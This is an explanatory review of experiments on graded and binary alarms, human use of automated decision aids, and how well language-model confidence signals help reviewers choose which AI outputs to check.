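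*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments on automated aids and found that people checked less, and followed alarms blindly more often, as the alarms' PPV rose. A graded alarm leads the same person to check some alerts and follow others blindly, because its grades have different PPVs.

Checking made people much more accurate, and equally so with either alarm, but people with the graded alarm completed more orders in the other task. Wiczorek and Manzey attribute this to the time and attention people saved. Based on the checking rates, people made about 54 checks per 100 containers with the graded alarm, compared with 63 with the binary one.

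The evidence for this saving is weaker than the evidence that people treat the grades differently. People with the graded alarm completed more orders whether or not they could check. Wiczorek and Manzey also state in their summary that checking slowed down the ordering task with the binary alarm but not with the graded one. That difference was not statistically significant, however, so the experiment does not show that grading makes checks less disruptive. The two later plant experiments found no gain in the ordering task, but they didn't allow checks, so they don't test the saving directly. The evidence that graded alarms free up time for people who can check comes largely from 30 participants in one experiment.

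Skipping checks on top-grade alerts saves time, but people miss the errors among them. They repaired about ten of the 16 red containers without looking, and on average just over one of those ten would have been fine without repair. At a penalty of 2 points per error, the nine or so skipped checks had to free enough time for about two more correct orders to make up for the lost points. One extra error per 100 containers may be too few to detect when comparing two small groups, which would explain why accuracy looked equal.

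People in this plant lost little by not checking red alarms, because those alarms were right 88% of the time throughout. If the alarm had become less reliable, people who had stopped checking red alarms would have been slow to find out. The same applies to a reviewer who accepts an AI system's high-confidence answers without checking them.

Selective checking also distorts what people learn about the alarm. Trust in the graded alarm was higher overall, but among people who could check, it fell during the session, while trust in the binary alarm rose. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the difference came from which alerts people checked. Those with the graded alarm mostly checked warnings, and about 70% of the time they found a good container. They seldom checked the red alarms, which were the most reliable. Another possible explanation is that people have little need to trust an alarm when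 one click tells them for certain whether it is right.

### A stricter binary alarm did better still

Zirk and colleagues recruited 60 students and analysed the results of 59. Each student used the lenient binary, strict binary, three-level or four-level alarm, and none could check the containers. After the practice round, the experimenters showed each student how many of the alarm's signals of each kind had been right and how many had been wrong.

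Students missed fewer faults with the strict binary alarm than with any of the other three. It also gave the highest combined sensitivity of person and alarm (the d′ calculated from the person's final decisions). The four-level alarm was better than the lenient binary alarm on sensitivity but not on missed faults, and the three-level alarm was not significantly better than the lenient binary alarm on either measure. The differences in needless repairs narrowly missed significance, and the students completed about as many orders with each alarm.

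The result on missed faults surprised the experimenters, because the strict alarm misses the most. It shows green for seven faulty containers per 100, while the others do so for one. But a lenient alarm's extra detections help only if people act on them, and most students acted on only some of the lenient alarm's alerts. With the strict alarm, 69% of alerts were true, and every student acted on every alert. Every student in that group had the same number of misses and the same number of needless repairs. They did what the alarm would have done if it had controlled the repairs, and since they had no other evidence, they could not have done better.

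Many students with the four-level alarm treated it much like the strict one. Ten of the 14 ignored at least 90% of the yellow warnings, and half acted on nearly all of the amber ones. Zirk and colleagues interpret this as a way to reduce the alarm's complexity. But the students may instead have worked out how best to respond, since no policy does better in this task. The experiment can't show whether people would also merge grades that called for different responses.

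The checking groups in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment are better evidence on this point. Warnings there needed a different response from red alarms, and people did treat the two differently. People seem able to use a middle grade when it serves a purpose. But neither plant experiment gave a strict binary alarm to people who could check, and according to the calculations for an ideal operator, such an alarm could do about as well as one with three levels.

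Zirk and colleagues conclude that, where people can't verify alerts, designers should make binary alarms stricter instead of adding levels. They doubt many designers will do this, because a manufacturer may be held responsible for a fault its alarm did not flag. They recommend the four-level alarm as a compromise, since it still flags nearly every fault and people respond to its higher grades. This compromise helps the designer more than the operator. If a fault shows yellow and the operator ignores it, as most students did, the fault is still missed, but responsibility for missing it now falls on the operator.

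The two later plant experiments had different results when comparing the lenient three-level system with the lenient binary alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues found that people made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels, while Zirk and colleagues found no significant benefit. Both experiments had about 15 people per group, and the second used rank-based tests with a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes a moderate benefit harder to detect. Four levels did better than the lenient binary alarm in both experiments.

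### When the extra level got in the way

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments, with 12 student pilots each, that found no general benefit from adding an intermediate level to a binary alert. The pilots did a tracking task in the middle of a screen while monitoring a map of nearby aircraft in the corner. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and pilots had to click on any that would come too close. The binary alert turned the border of the map red or spoke the word "conflict". The graded version added an amber border, or the word "traffic", for borderline cases.

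In the first experiment, tracking errors were about 7% larger with the graded alert. Pilots responded faster with the graded alert when tracking was easy, but more slowly when tracking was hard. By contrast, both Sorkin and colleagues and Bustamante and Bliss found that grading helped most when people were busy. In the second experiment, which had more false alarms and fewer misses, pilots detected conflicts less accurately with the graded alert when tracking was hard.

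Colcombe reports these experiments together with two more, in which pilots did calculations instead of tracking. In two of the four experiments, pilots took longer to respond when the alert was graded. Accuracy improved in only one, and only when the alert was spoken. The graded alert never improved performance on the tracking or calculation task, even though protecting that performance was the main reason to expect a benefit.

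Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was a likelihood alarm. The system chose its alert level from the distance at which the aircraft would pass, much as a car's collision warning becomes more urgent as the gap closes. Such a signal indicates how near a danger is, whereas a likelihood alarm indicates how probable it is that a danger exists.

The objection is fair about the design, but the alert levels did differ in how likely a real conflict was, and a pilot would have been right to treat amber as "maybe". Wickens and Colcombe's counts for the first experiment show that 81% of aircraft with a red alert were real conflicts, compared with 48% of those with an amber alert and 28% of those with no alert.

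A better explanation may be the kind of case that received an amber alert. The system used amber only for aircraft that would pass at three miles, which counted as a conflict, or at four, which did not. These cases were also the hardest to judge by eye, so looking helped pilots least when the alert was amber. In the plant, a container with a warning was no harder to inspect than any other, and one look at the picture was enough. The pilots could also watch the map all the time, so they depended less on the alert. Colcombe makes a similar reservation and suggests that graded alerts could be much more useful where operators can't easily see the raw data.

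### Students, frequent faults and easy checks

Nearly all of these participants were students, tested in sessions lasting minutes or a few hours. They also knew the alarms unusually well. In the plant experiments, they heard a sound after each mistake in practice, and in the last two, the experimenters then told them how reliable each signal was. Schuler found that people who received such figures adapted slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience, but both groups had feedback to learn from. An operator whose alarms are rarely followed up may never learn how reliable an amber alarm is.

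The plant's faults were also common, at 30 in every 100 containers. Experimenters choose high rates because a short session would otherwise contain too few faults to study. Bustamante and Bliss used a much lower rate, with a 1% chance of a problem in any second, and still found that grading helped. But their alarm had a d′ of nearly 4, which is why its top grade could be right 88% of the time. The plant's alarm had a d′ of 1.7, so if only 3 in every 100 containers were faulty, its red light would be right about a third of the time. Many people in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues ignored alarms this unreliable, so there is little reason to expect that people would still act on every red light.

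The checks are probably the least realistic part of the experiment. Wiczorek and Manzey acknowledge that their check was quick, easy and always conclusive, which may be why people checked 92% of the warnings. In a real control room, the evidence can take a long time to find and still be ambiguous. If checks take longer, people have more reason to skip them at every grade, and the errors they let through will no longer be confined to the top grade. The plant's operators also had no opinion about a container until they clicked on it, whereas a doctor given an AI system's reading of a scan usually already has an opinion and has to decide how much weight to give the grade.

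## Do people combine a graded rating with their own judgement?

When a doctor and an AI system both read a scan, the doctor has to reconcile two opinions, either of which could be wrong. The operators in the plant experiments didn't have this problem, because they either had only the light to go on or could get the answer by counting marks in a picture. A grade should help the doctor by showing how much contrary evidence is needed before overruling the system. But in recent experiments where people had both their own evidence and the system's, grading mostly failed to make them more accurate.

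### Three models of how people use an aid

Suppose a person has to decide whether an image is mostly orange or mostly blue, and both kinds are equally common. An aid rates orange as 95% likely, which is odds of 19 to 1. Judging from the image alone, the person thinks blue is four times as likely as orange. If the person and the aid make their errors independently, the correct combined odds are 19 divided by 4, or nearly 5 to 1 on orange, so the person should accept the aid's answer. If the aid had rated orange at only 70%, or 7 to 3, the person should have answered blue.

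Psychologists call this optimal weighting. A person who did it perfectly would reach a discrimination of:

team d′ = √(d′human² + d′aid²)

A binary aid gives only a verdict, so the person can't tell a 95% case from a 70% one. In the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, the person adjusts their own threshold, or criterion, based on the aid's verdict. For example, if the aid is right 93% of the time and its verdict is orange, the odds that orange is correct are about 13 to 1. The person should answer blue only if their own evidence for blue is strong enough to outweigh those odds.

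Probability matching, which also appeared in the alarm experiments, takes less thought. If an aid is right 93% of the time, people using this strategy accept its answer in 93% of cases and use their own judgement in the rest, regardless of how strong the evidence is in each case.

### People did worse than the aid alone

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with these models. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each dot had only a 52% chance of being the main colour. Before each image, an aid with a d′ of 3 showed its verdict and a rating, such as "Orange 2.14". The experimenters told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time and that a higher rating meant it was more likely to be right. A second group saw the verdict without the rating. Both groups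 also judged images without the aid, and the analysis covered 36 people in each group.

The aid raised people's d′ by 0.48 with the ratings and by 0.55 without them. In a third experiment, which had ratings and awarded points for correct answers, the gain was 0.58.

In the first experiment, people's d′ with the aid was 1.06 below optimal weighting and 0.75 below the best use of a binary verdict. The ratings could therefore have added 0.31 for someone who already used the verdict perfectly, which is less than half of the 0.75 that people lost by using the verdict badly.

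The table converts these results into errors. The shortfalls imply that people had a d′ of about 2.15 without the aid, and the error counts assume no bias towards either colour. (The actual error rates were slightly higher, at about 16% without the aid and 10% with it.)

| Way of deciding | d′ | Errors per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the aid | 2.15 | 14.1 |
| Participants with the aid's verdict and rating | 2.63 | 9.4 |
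| Copying the aid every time | 3.00 | 6.7 |
| Best use of the verdict alone | 3.38 | 4.6 |
| Copying the aid unless its rating is below 0.6 | 3.47 | 4.1 |
| Optimal weighting | 3.69 | 3.3 |

People would have made fewer errors if they had copied the aid without looking at the images. Looking at them could help only someone who knew when to overrule the aid.

The ratings gave people an easy way to tell when to rely on the aid. The aid's rating was below 0.6 for about one image in six, and on those images its verdict was right only 71% of the time. People's own judgement was right about 86% of the time, so they should have relied on that instead. On the other images, the aid was right 98% of the time, and they should have copied its verdict. Bartlett and McCarley suggest a rule of this kind, and by this calculation it beats even the best use of the verdict alone. People following it only have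 to choose which source to use, without weighing evidence. The ratings therefore offered people who were using the verdict badly much more than the 0.31 they offered an ideal user.

Imprecise weighting can't explain much of the shortfall either. Bartlett and McCarley calculated that people would have performed only 0.09 below optimal weighting if they had weighted their own evidence and the aid's equally, even though the aid's was better.

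The optimal weighting formula assumes that the person's errors are independent of the aid's. This was true in the experiment, because the computer generated the aid's evidence separately from the dots. The formula is too optimistic for many real teams, because a doctor and an AI system that read the same scan will tend to find the same cases hard. If the random errors in the person's and the aid's evidence had a correlation of 0.5, the best possible d′ for the team in the table would be about 3.1, barely better than the aid's own.

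Bartlett and McCarley conclude that people seem to have ignored the ratings entirely, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that people underused the aid. They compared overall performance and did not report whether people accepted the verdict more often when the rating was high. The 95% interval for the difference between the first two groups is also consistent with the ratings adding up to 0.27 to d′, which is most of what the ratings could have added for an ideal user. The third experiment makes a benefit of that size less likely, since its participants also had ratings and gained about as much as people without ratings.

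### Why people overrule a good aid

Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to all three experiments and found that people moved their thresholds in the right direction after each verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. People overruled the aid when their own evidence against it was stronger than about 3.5 to 1, but they should have waited for 13 to 1. A threshold of 3.5 to 1 would be right for an aid that was correct 78% of the time. Psychologists call these small adjustments "sluggish", and several earlier experiments found them too.

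Probability matching predicted people's overall d′ most closely, with an average error of 0.11. But someone who was matching would very rarely overrule this aid, and people overruled it much more often. Bartlett and McCarley therefore doubt that people were actually matching, but they recommend it as a rough forecast of how well a person and an aid will do together.

Adjusting the threshold too little explains only part of the loss. Someone who always moved their threshold half as far as they should would have a d′ of about 3.0, which is as good as copying the aid and well above the 2.63 that people achieved. The rest could come from differences between people, or from individuals using the aid inconsistently.

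Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, found evidence that people use a binary aid inconsistently. Participants used numerical readings to tell signal from noise, and some groups saw more variable readings, which made the task harder. The study compared three accounts of how people used the aid. In the first, they always make sluggish adjustments in response to it. In the second, they defer to it in some cases and ignore it in others. The third account, which fitted best, is that people switch at random between these two strategies from one case to the next. Tikhomirov and colleagues conclude that people use aids inefficiently in more than one way.

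People's difficulty seems to come partly from working with a machine. McCarley's 2020 conference paper, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that people who worked with an aid combined the evidence much less efficiently than pairs of people did, even though the aid gave an estimate of its certainty with each verdict. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) found that people who searched luggage images with an aid fell even further short of the ideal than people in abstract tasks, such as those with coloured dots. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found that people waste more of an aid's help when the aid is very reliable or the task is hard.

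A person might underuse an aid because they trust it too little or because they trust themselves too much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) separated these two explanations in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true, and could search the web before answering. An AI system gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true. When the AI was confident, people who saw its probability were less accurate than the AI alone, just as people in the dot experiment were less accurate than the aid. Agarwal and colleagues compared answers given with and without the AI, and estimated that people gave the AI's probability about the right weight but gave too much weight to their own evidence.

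If that is also the cause in other tasks, making the AI's rating clearer or more precise will not help much, because the rating isn't what people misjudge. The fact-checking results fit this prediction, since people did about as well with a three-level version of the AI's assessment as with the exact probability. Agarwal and colleagues did not test a two-level version, so their experiment can't show whether three levels are better than a yes-or-no verdict. They also point out that earlier researchers had blamed too little trust in the AI, so the cause may vary from task to task.

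### Changing the numbers and the words

In the dot experiment, a rating of 2.14 from the aid meant that its verdict was 99.8% likely to be right, while a rating of 0.3 meant about 71%. The experimenters had not told participants how to convert ratings into probabilities, so the ratings might have failed only because people couldn't interpret them.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested this explanation with the same kind of images and another 93%-reliable aid. In two experiments, the aid's verdict came with a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a third, it came with a description of the aid's confidence in words, either alone or with a visual scale. People did about equally well with every format, even when the rating had been converted into a probability, but always much worse than they could have.

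Which probability people receive matters more. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had 60 students keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick while an automatic detector searched drone photographs for people and either sounded an alert or stayed silent. Students could switch to the photographs to check for themselves, but couldn't control the circle while they looked. Each student used a weaker detector (d′ 1.5) and a stronger one (d′ 3), and the experimenters told each group something different about the detectors' reliability. The table shows the results for the weaker detector.

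| What the group learned | Figures | Silent cases left unchecked | Score on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74% | 47% | 10.6 |
| Predictive values | alerts right 54% of the time, silence right 92% | 84% | 11.0 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% of threats flagged, 69% of safe cases left silent | 38% | 9.9 |

Across both detectors, students who knew the hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly lower than either of the other groups. These rates describe how often the detector is right when there is or isn't a threat, but the student doesn't know whether there is one. To work out how likely a threat is after an alert or silence, the student has to combine the rates with the base rate, which the experimenters did not disclose. A predictive value gives that likelihood directly.

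Accuracy on the photographs was about the same in all three groups, so the better information did not help students find more threats. The higher scores came from the joystick task, because students wasted less time checking when the detector was silent. Du and colleagues gave figures to every group, so they can't say whether hit rates are worse than no information.

Du and colleagues also treat 92% as the ideal share of silent cases to leave unchecked, because silence was right 92% of the time. This is probability matching, but all silent cases look the same, so the best policy is usually to check all of them or none, depending on how much effort a check takes. A graded signal could help by showing which silent cases are doubtful.

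The wording of a rating can also change what people do, though not always as a designer would expect. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 people with no medical training to look for simulated cancers in mammograms, a tenth of which contained one. An aid labelled suspicious images "Cancer Present" for some groups and "Cancer Likely" for others. For half of the groups, it also labelled the remaining images "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

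People were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue when the message was "Cancer Present". But they also depended on it more, in that the gap between the numbers of cancers they missed with and without a warning was larger. "Cancer Likely" reduced this gap. The group that missed the fewest cancers saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and no message on the others. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that design in clinics.

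The smaller gap with "Cancer Likely" is weak evidence that cautious wording protects people from an aid's errors. In one of the two groups that saw this wording, people missed more cancers when the aid flagged them than when it didn't. Patterson and Kunar can't explain this result. It would shrink the average gap whether or not people were being more careful. They also had no group without an aid, so they couldn't measure over-reliance in the strict sense.

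Neither message was accurate. In each session, the aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so a flagged image had an 18% chance of containing a cancer. Most people would not call that "likely", let alone "present". Each group also saw the same wording on every warning, so the experiment tested two ways of phrasing a binary alert. A graded aid would have used "present" for the strongest cases and "likely" for weaker ones, giving people a reason to treat them differently.

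### Why the alarm results look better

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) does report how people responded to each of two confidence grades. In its experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the system was "highly confident" (90%) or "somewhat confident" (60%). They used this information, taking longer and rejecting more of the system's advice, both good and bad, when it was only somewhat confident. But they were no more accurate overall than the students who saw no confidence level.

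Part of the reason may be that the lower grade was still right more often than not. Someone with no opinion of their own should accept advice whether it is 60% or 90% likely to be right. The grade was useful only to students who could tell good advice from bad by examining the mission, and becoming more suspicious in general did not help them do that. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information helped pilots deal with ice on their aircraft. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could improve their accuracy simply by rejecting it.

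Grading also had the potential to prevent more errors in the alarm experiments. In the plant, the usual comparison was with a lenient binary alarm, and grading could prevent 12 errors per 100 containers for an ideal operator. The binary aid in the dot experiment had the best threshold for two equally common colours and equal penalties, and even perfect use of the ratings could prevent only about one more error per 100 images. The dot experiment therefore resembles the comparison by Zirk and colleagues, in which a well-placed binary alarm did at least as well as a graded one. This similarity suggests that the two lines of research disagree less than they seem to.

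The experiments also differ in what people could gain by using the grades. Participants in the dot and vehicle experiments had only one task, so they had no other use for any attention they saved. In several of the alarm experiments, and in the one by Du and colleagues, people had a second, competing task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that people depend more on confidence information when they are too busy to verify advice. Being busy can't be the whole explanation, because the pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe were busy too and got no overall benefit from a graded alert. But those pilots could watch the map of nearby aircraft all the time, which makes their task more like the dot experiment than the plant.

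The plant's operators also had an easier decision. They needed the grade only to decide whether to look, because looking gave them the answer. In the dot experiment, people were still unsure after looking, so they had to decide how far to trust their eyes over the aid. Reviewers of AI work face both situations. Someone who can test code decisively needs the grade only to choose which pieces to test. An examiner deciding whether an essay deserves a higher mark than the AI gave it must weigh their own uncertain opinion against the AI's, and these experiments give little reason to expect that a confidence score will make that judgement more accurate.

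## How does weak discrimination limit what grading can do?

Even a reviewer whose checks catch every error may not have time to check every output. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them are wrong, and the reviewer has time to check 200. The best plan is to check the 200 with the lowest confidence. The number of errors this finds depends entirely on the signal's discrimination.

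The table assumes that the scores of right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width. AUROC is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| d′ | AUROC | Errors found in 200 checks | Error rate among the 800 unchecked | Checks needed to find 80 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20 | 10.0% | 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 34 | 8.2% | 650 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 51 | 6.1% | 470 |
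| 2 | 0.92 | 81 | 2.4% | 190 |

At a d′ of 0.5, the outputs that the reviewer accepts without checking are nearly as error-prone as the whole batch. Even at a d′ of 1, the reviewer misses about half of the errors.

A perfect signal would put all 100 errors at the front of the queue, leaving none among the 800 unchecked outputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. In this example, the gap is the error rate in the fourth column. Better scoring can close only part of it. If the information given to the AI doesn't determine the right answer, no score based on that information can fully separate right answers from wrong ones.

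Grades divide this queue into groups, so they can't order the outputs better than the underlying score does, but they can make the order worse. Suppose d′ is 1 and the designer labels the 400 least confident outputs "low confidence" without showing the scores. That group contains about 74 errors, but the reviewer has to pick 200 outputs from it at random and finds only about 37, compared with 51 when the scores are visible. Rabanser and Papernot advise against grouping scores into a few bins for this reason. A single cut after the 200th output would avoid the loss.

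### Calibration does not improve the order

Developers often report how well calibrated a model is, but good calibration doesn't help the reviewer choose which outputs to check. If the AI labels all 1,000 outputs "90%", it is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer has to pick at random and finds only 20 errors.

Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, can't detect this problem. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model always says "90%" and is right 90% of the time, all its answers fall into one group with no gap, so its ECE is zero. Some real models come close to constant confidence. The small models tested in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) mostly gave 87–97% of their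 answers a confidence at the top of the scale.

The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Here the calibration error is based on squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and uncertainty is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones. If 90% of answers are right, a signal that always shows 90% has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A perfect signal would have a resolution of 0.09 and a Brier score of zero.

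Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* that one signal can be better than another on one of the two properties and worse on the other. They compared several confidence signals from small language models on the same 842 questions. The models answered 28% of them correctly. One signal was the model's choice among five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted into probabilities. Another was how much ten sampled answers to the same question agreed.

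| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in words | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The maximum possible resolution on these questions was about 0.20. The verbal labels had half the calibration error of the agreement signal, but also half its resolution. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the probabilities from the labels stayed close to the models' average accuracy, like those of a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. A developer who chose between these signals by calibration error would pick the worse one for deciding what to check.

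Recalibration usually doesn't help with this choice either. Most methods stretch or squeeze the confidence scale, so every "95%" might become "80%", but the queue stays in the same order. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers much less well in the African languages (AUROC 0.60, against 0.82 in English). A model could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding its English error rate, if it started with those it was most confident about. Recalibrating each language separately reduced the calibration error but left that share unchanged.

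Moving errors towards the front of the queue requires a method that reorders the outputs. In image-recognition tests, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, improved calibration but hardly changed the selective classification gap. Temperature scaling can reorder a few cases when there are more than two possible answers. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

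Training a model to be calibrated can have the same limitation. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small reasoning model for giving confidence that matched its accuracy. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model gave nearly all its answers one of a few high confidence values, and it mostly learned to move answers among those values. When Wang and colleagues trained models on examples covering the whole confidence scale before applying the reward, the same kind of reward improved both calibration and discrimination.

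### What calibration is for

The reviewer with 200 checks doesn't need calibrated scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes this point about any rule that sends a fixed share of cases for review, since such a rule uses the scores only to rank the cases.

Calibration matters when the reviewer acts on the confidence score itself. At a d′ of 1, the 200th output in the queue has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so with calibrated scores the rule "check everything below 85% confidence" would select the first 200 outputs. If the AI were overconfident and always stated half the true chance of error, a reviewer following the rule would check only about 49 outputs and find 20 errors. A reviewer who checked the 200 least confident outputs would still find 51, as would one following the rule with recalibrated scores.

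Even a perfectly calibrated signal offers a reviewer little if it discriminates weakly. At a d′ of 0.5, it would give about nine in ten outputs a confidence between 82% and 96%. A reviewer who checked only outputs with more than a 25% chance of being wrong, the limit from the plant example, would check about 9 of the 1,000, of which two or three would be wrong. At a d′ of 2, the reviewer would check about 122, of which 67 would be wrong. A designer can give a weak signal as many colours as a strong one, but if the colours represent calibrated probabilities, the reviewer should respond to most of them in the same way.

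### Rare problems weaken every alert

Alerts become less reliable as problems become rarer, even if discrimination stays the same. For each grade, a simple rule gives the odds of a fault:

odds after the signal = odds before it × likelihood ratio

In the plant experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, the red light of the graded alarms came on for 14 of 30 faulty containers and 2 of 70 good ones. It was therefore about 16 times as common among faulty containers as among good ones, and this ratio is its likelihood ratio. The table applies the rule to each light at the plant's base rate of 30% and at a base rate of 1%.

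| Light | Faulty containers (of 30) | Good containers (of 70) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault, base rate 30% | Chance of a fault, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 14 | 2 | 16 | 88% | 14% |
| Amber (four levels) | 9 | 9 | 2.3 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Yellow (four levels) | 6 | 28 | 0.5 | 18% | 0.5% |
| Yellow (three levels) | 15 | 37 | 0.95 | 29% | 0.9% |
| Green | 1 | 31 | 0.08 | 3% | 0.08% |

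At a base rate of 1%, about six out of seven red lights are false, so the operator no longer has any grade that justifies acting without a check.

A stricter threshold could make red reliable again, but red would then miss almost all faults. With the plant's d′ of 1.7 and a base rate of 1%, a red light that was right 88% of the time would catch only about 3 in every 1,000 faults. To be that reliable and still catch nearly half of the faults, the monitor would need a d′ of about 3.1.

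The yellow light of the three-level alarm is almost useless as evidence at any base rate. It came with the message that the molecular weight was "potentially too high", but a fault was slightly less likely after a yellow light (29%) than before the monitor examined the container (30%). The 52 containers that got a yellow light come from the part of the scale where the two bell curves cross, so a good container is about as likely to land there as a faulty one.

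When errors are rarer, a reviewer with a fixed number of checks still finds about the same share of them, but needs more checks to find each one. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong and d′ is still 1, checking the 200 least confident finds five or six of the errors, or about one for every 36 checks instead of one for every four.

### Is the limit in the signal or in its users?

In the 1,000-output example, cases are selected by score and each check gives a definite answer, so only the quality of the signal and the available time limit the result. People who have to weigh a signal against their own uncertain judgement can also fail to use some of the information it provides.

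Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best result that a person could achieve with a yes-or-no aid. They found that this formula gives a good approximation:

best team d′ ≈ √(d′human² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′human × d′aid)

The last term reflects the information that the aid loses by answering only yes or no. Without that term, the formula becomes the one for optimal weighting, which applies to an aid that gives exact ratings. The difference between the two formulas is the most that grading could add.

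When the aid is weak, exact ratings improve only slightly on yes-or-no answers. For a person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 0.5, Meyer and Kuchar calculated a best combined d′ of 1.08 with yes-or-no answers, and exact ratings would raise it to 1.12. With an aid whose d′ is 2, the corresponding figures are 2.06 and 2.24. These figures all assume that the person's errors are independent of the aid's.

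Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested how close people come to such limits in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. They had 80 students sort products into intact and faulty by judging the lengths of bars in a picture. Working alone, the students had a d′ of 1.79. Half then used a yes-or-no aid that was right 90% of the time (d′ 2.6), and the other half used one that was right 70% of the time (d′ 1.05). Within each half, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

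With the strong aid, students reached 2.48 with feedback and 2.0 without it, so both groups would have done better by copying the aid. With the weak aid, they fell to 1.6, significantly below their unaided level. An ideal user could have gained slightly from the weak aid, reaching about 1.9, but giving the aid a little too much weight can cancel such a small gain. Tiredness may also explain some of the fall, because every student did the unaided task first and no group continued without an aid.

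*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's discrimination and the 60% aid did not. But people did nearly as well as they could have with the 60% aid, and fell far short of what was possible with the other two. People tend to give any aid little weight, which is about right for an aid that is close to guessing but too little for a more reliable one.

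The 60% aid's weak signal therefore limited how much it could help. If the aid made both kinds of error equally often, its d′ was about 0.5, and even with exact ratings it could have raised a person's d′ from 2.0 to only 2.06. With the better aids, the limit came mostly from the users.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared graded with binary signals at each level of discrimination, which neither of the experiments above did. Graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which appeared in 30% of the images. A simulated detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Its binary version showed "Danger" or "Safe", and its graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for doubtful images. Each student used both versions at one level of reliability.

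The versions did not differ significantly at 70% and 80% reliability. At 90%, the students did significantly worse with the graded messages. Their average d′ was 1.87, below the detector's 2.56. The table compares the results from Zhou and from Wiczorek and Meyer with the theoretical limits. Zhou puts the students' unaided d′ at roughly 2 but reports no unaided test, so the limits for that experiment are approximate.

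| Experiment and aid | Aid alone | People alone | Best possible | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiczorek and Meyer, weak binary | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, strong binary, no feedback | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, strong binary, feedback | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Zhou, 70% binary | 1.05 | about 2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Zhou, 80% binary | 1.68 | about 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
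| Zhou, 90% binary | 2.56 | about 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Zhou, 90% graded | 2.56 | about 2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Zhou describes the 70% binary result as a gain of about 70% over the detector alone. But if the students' unaided d′ was about 2, the weak detector made them perform worse, as the weak aid did in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment.

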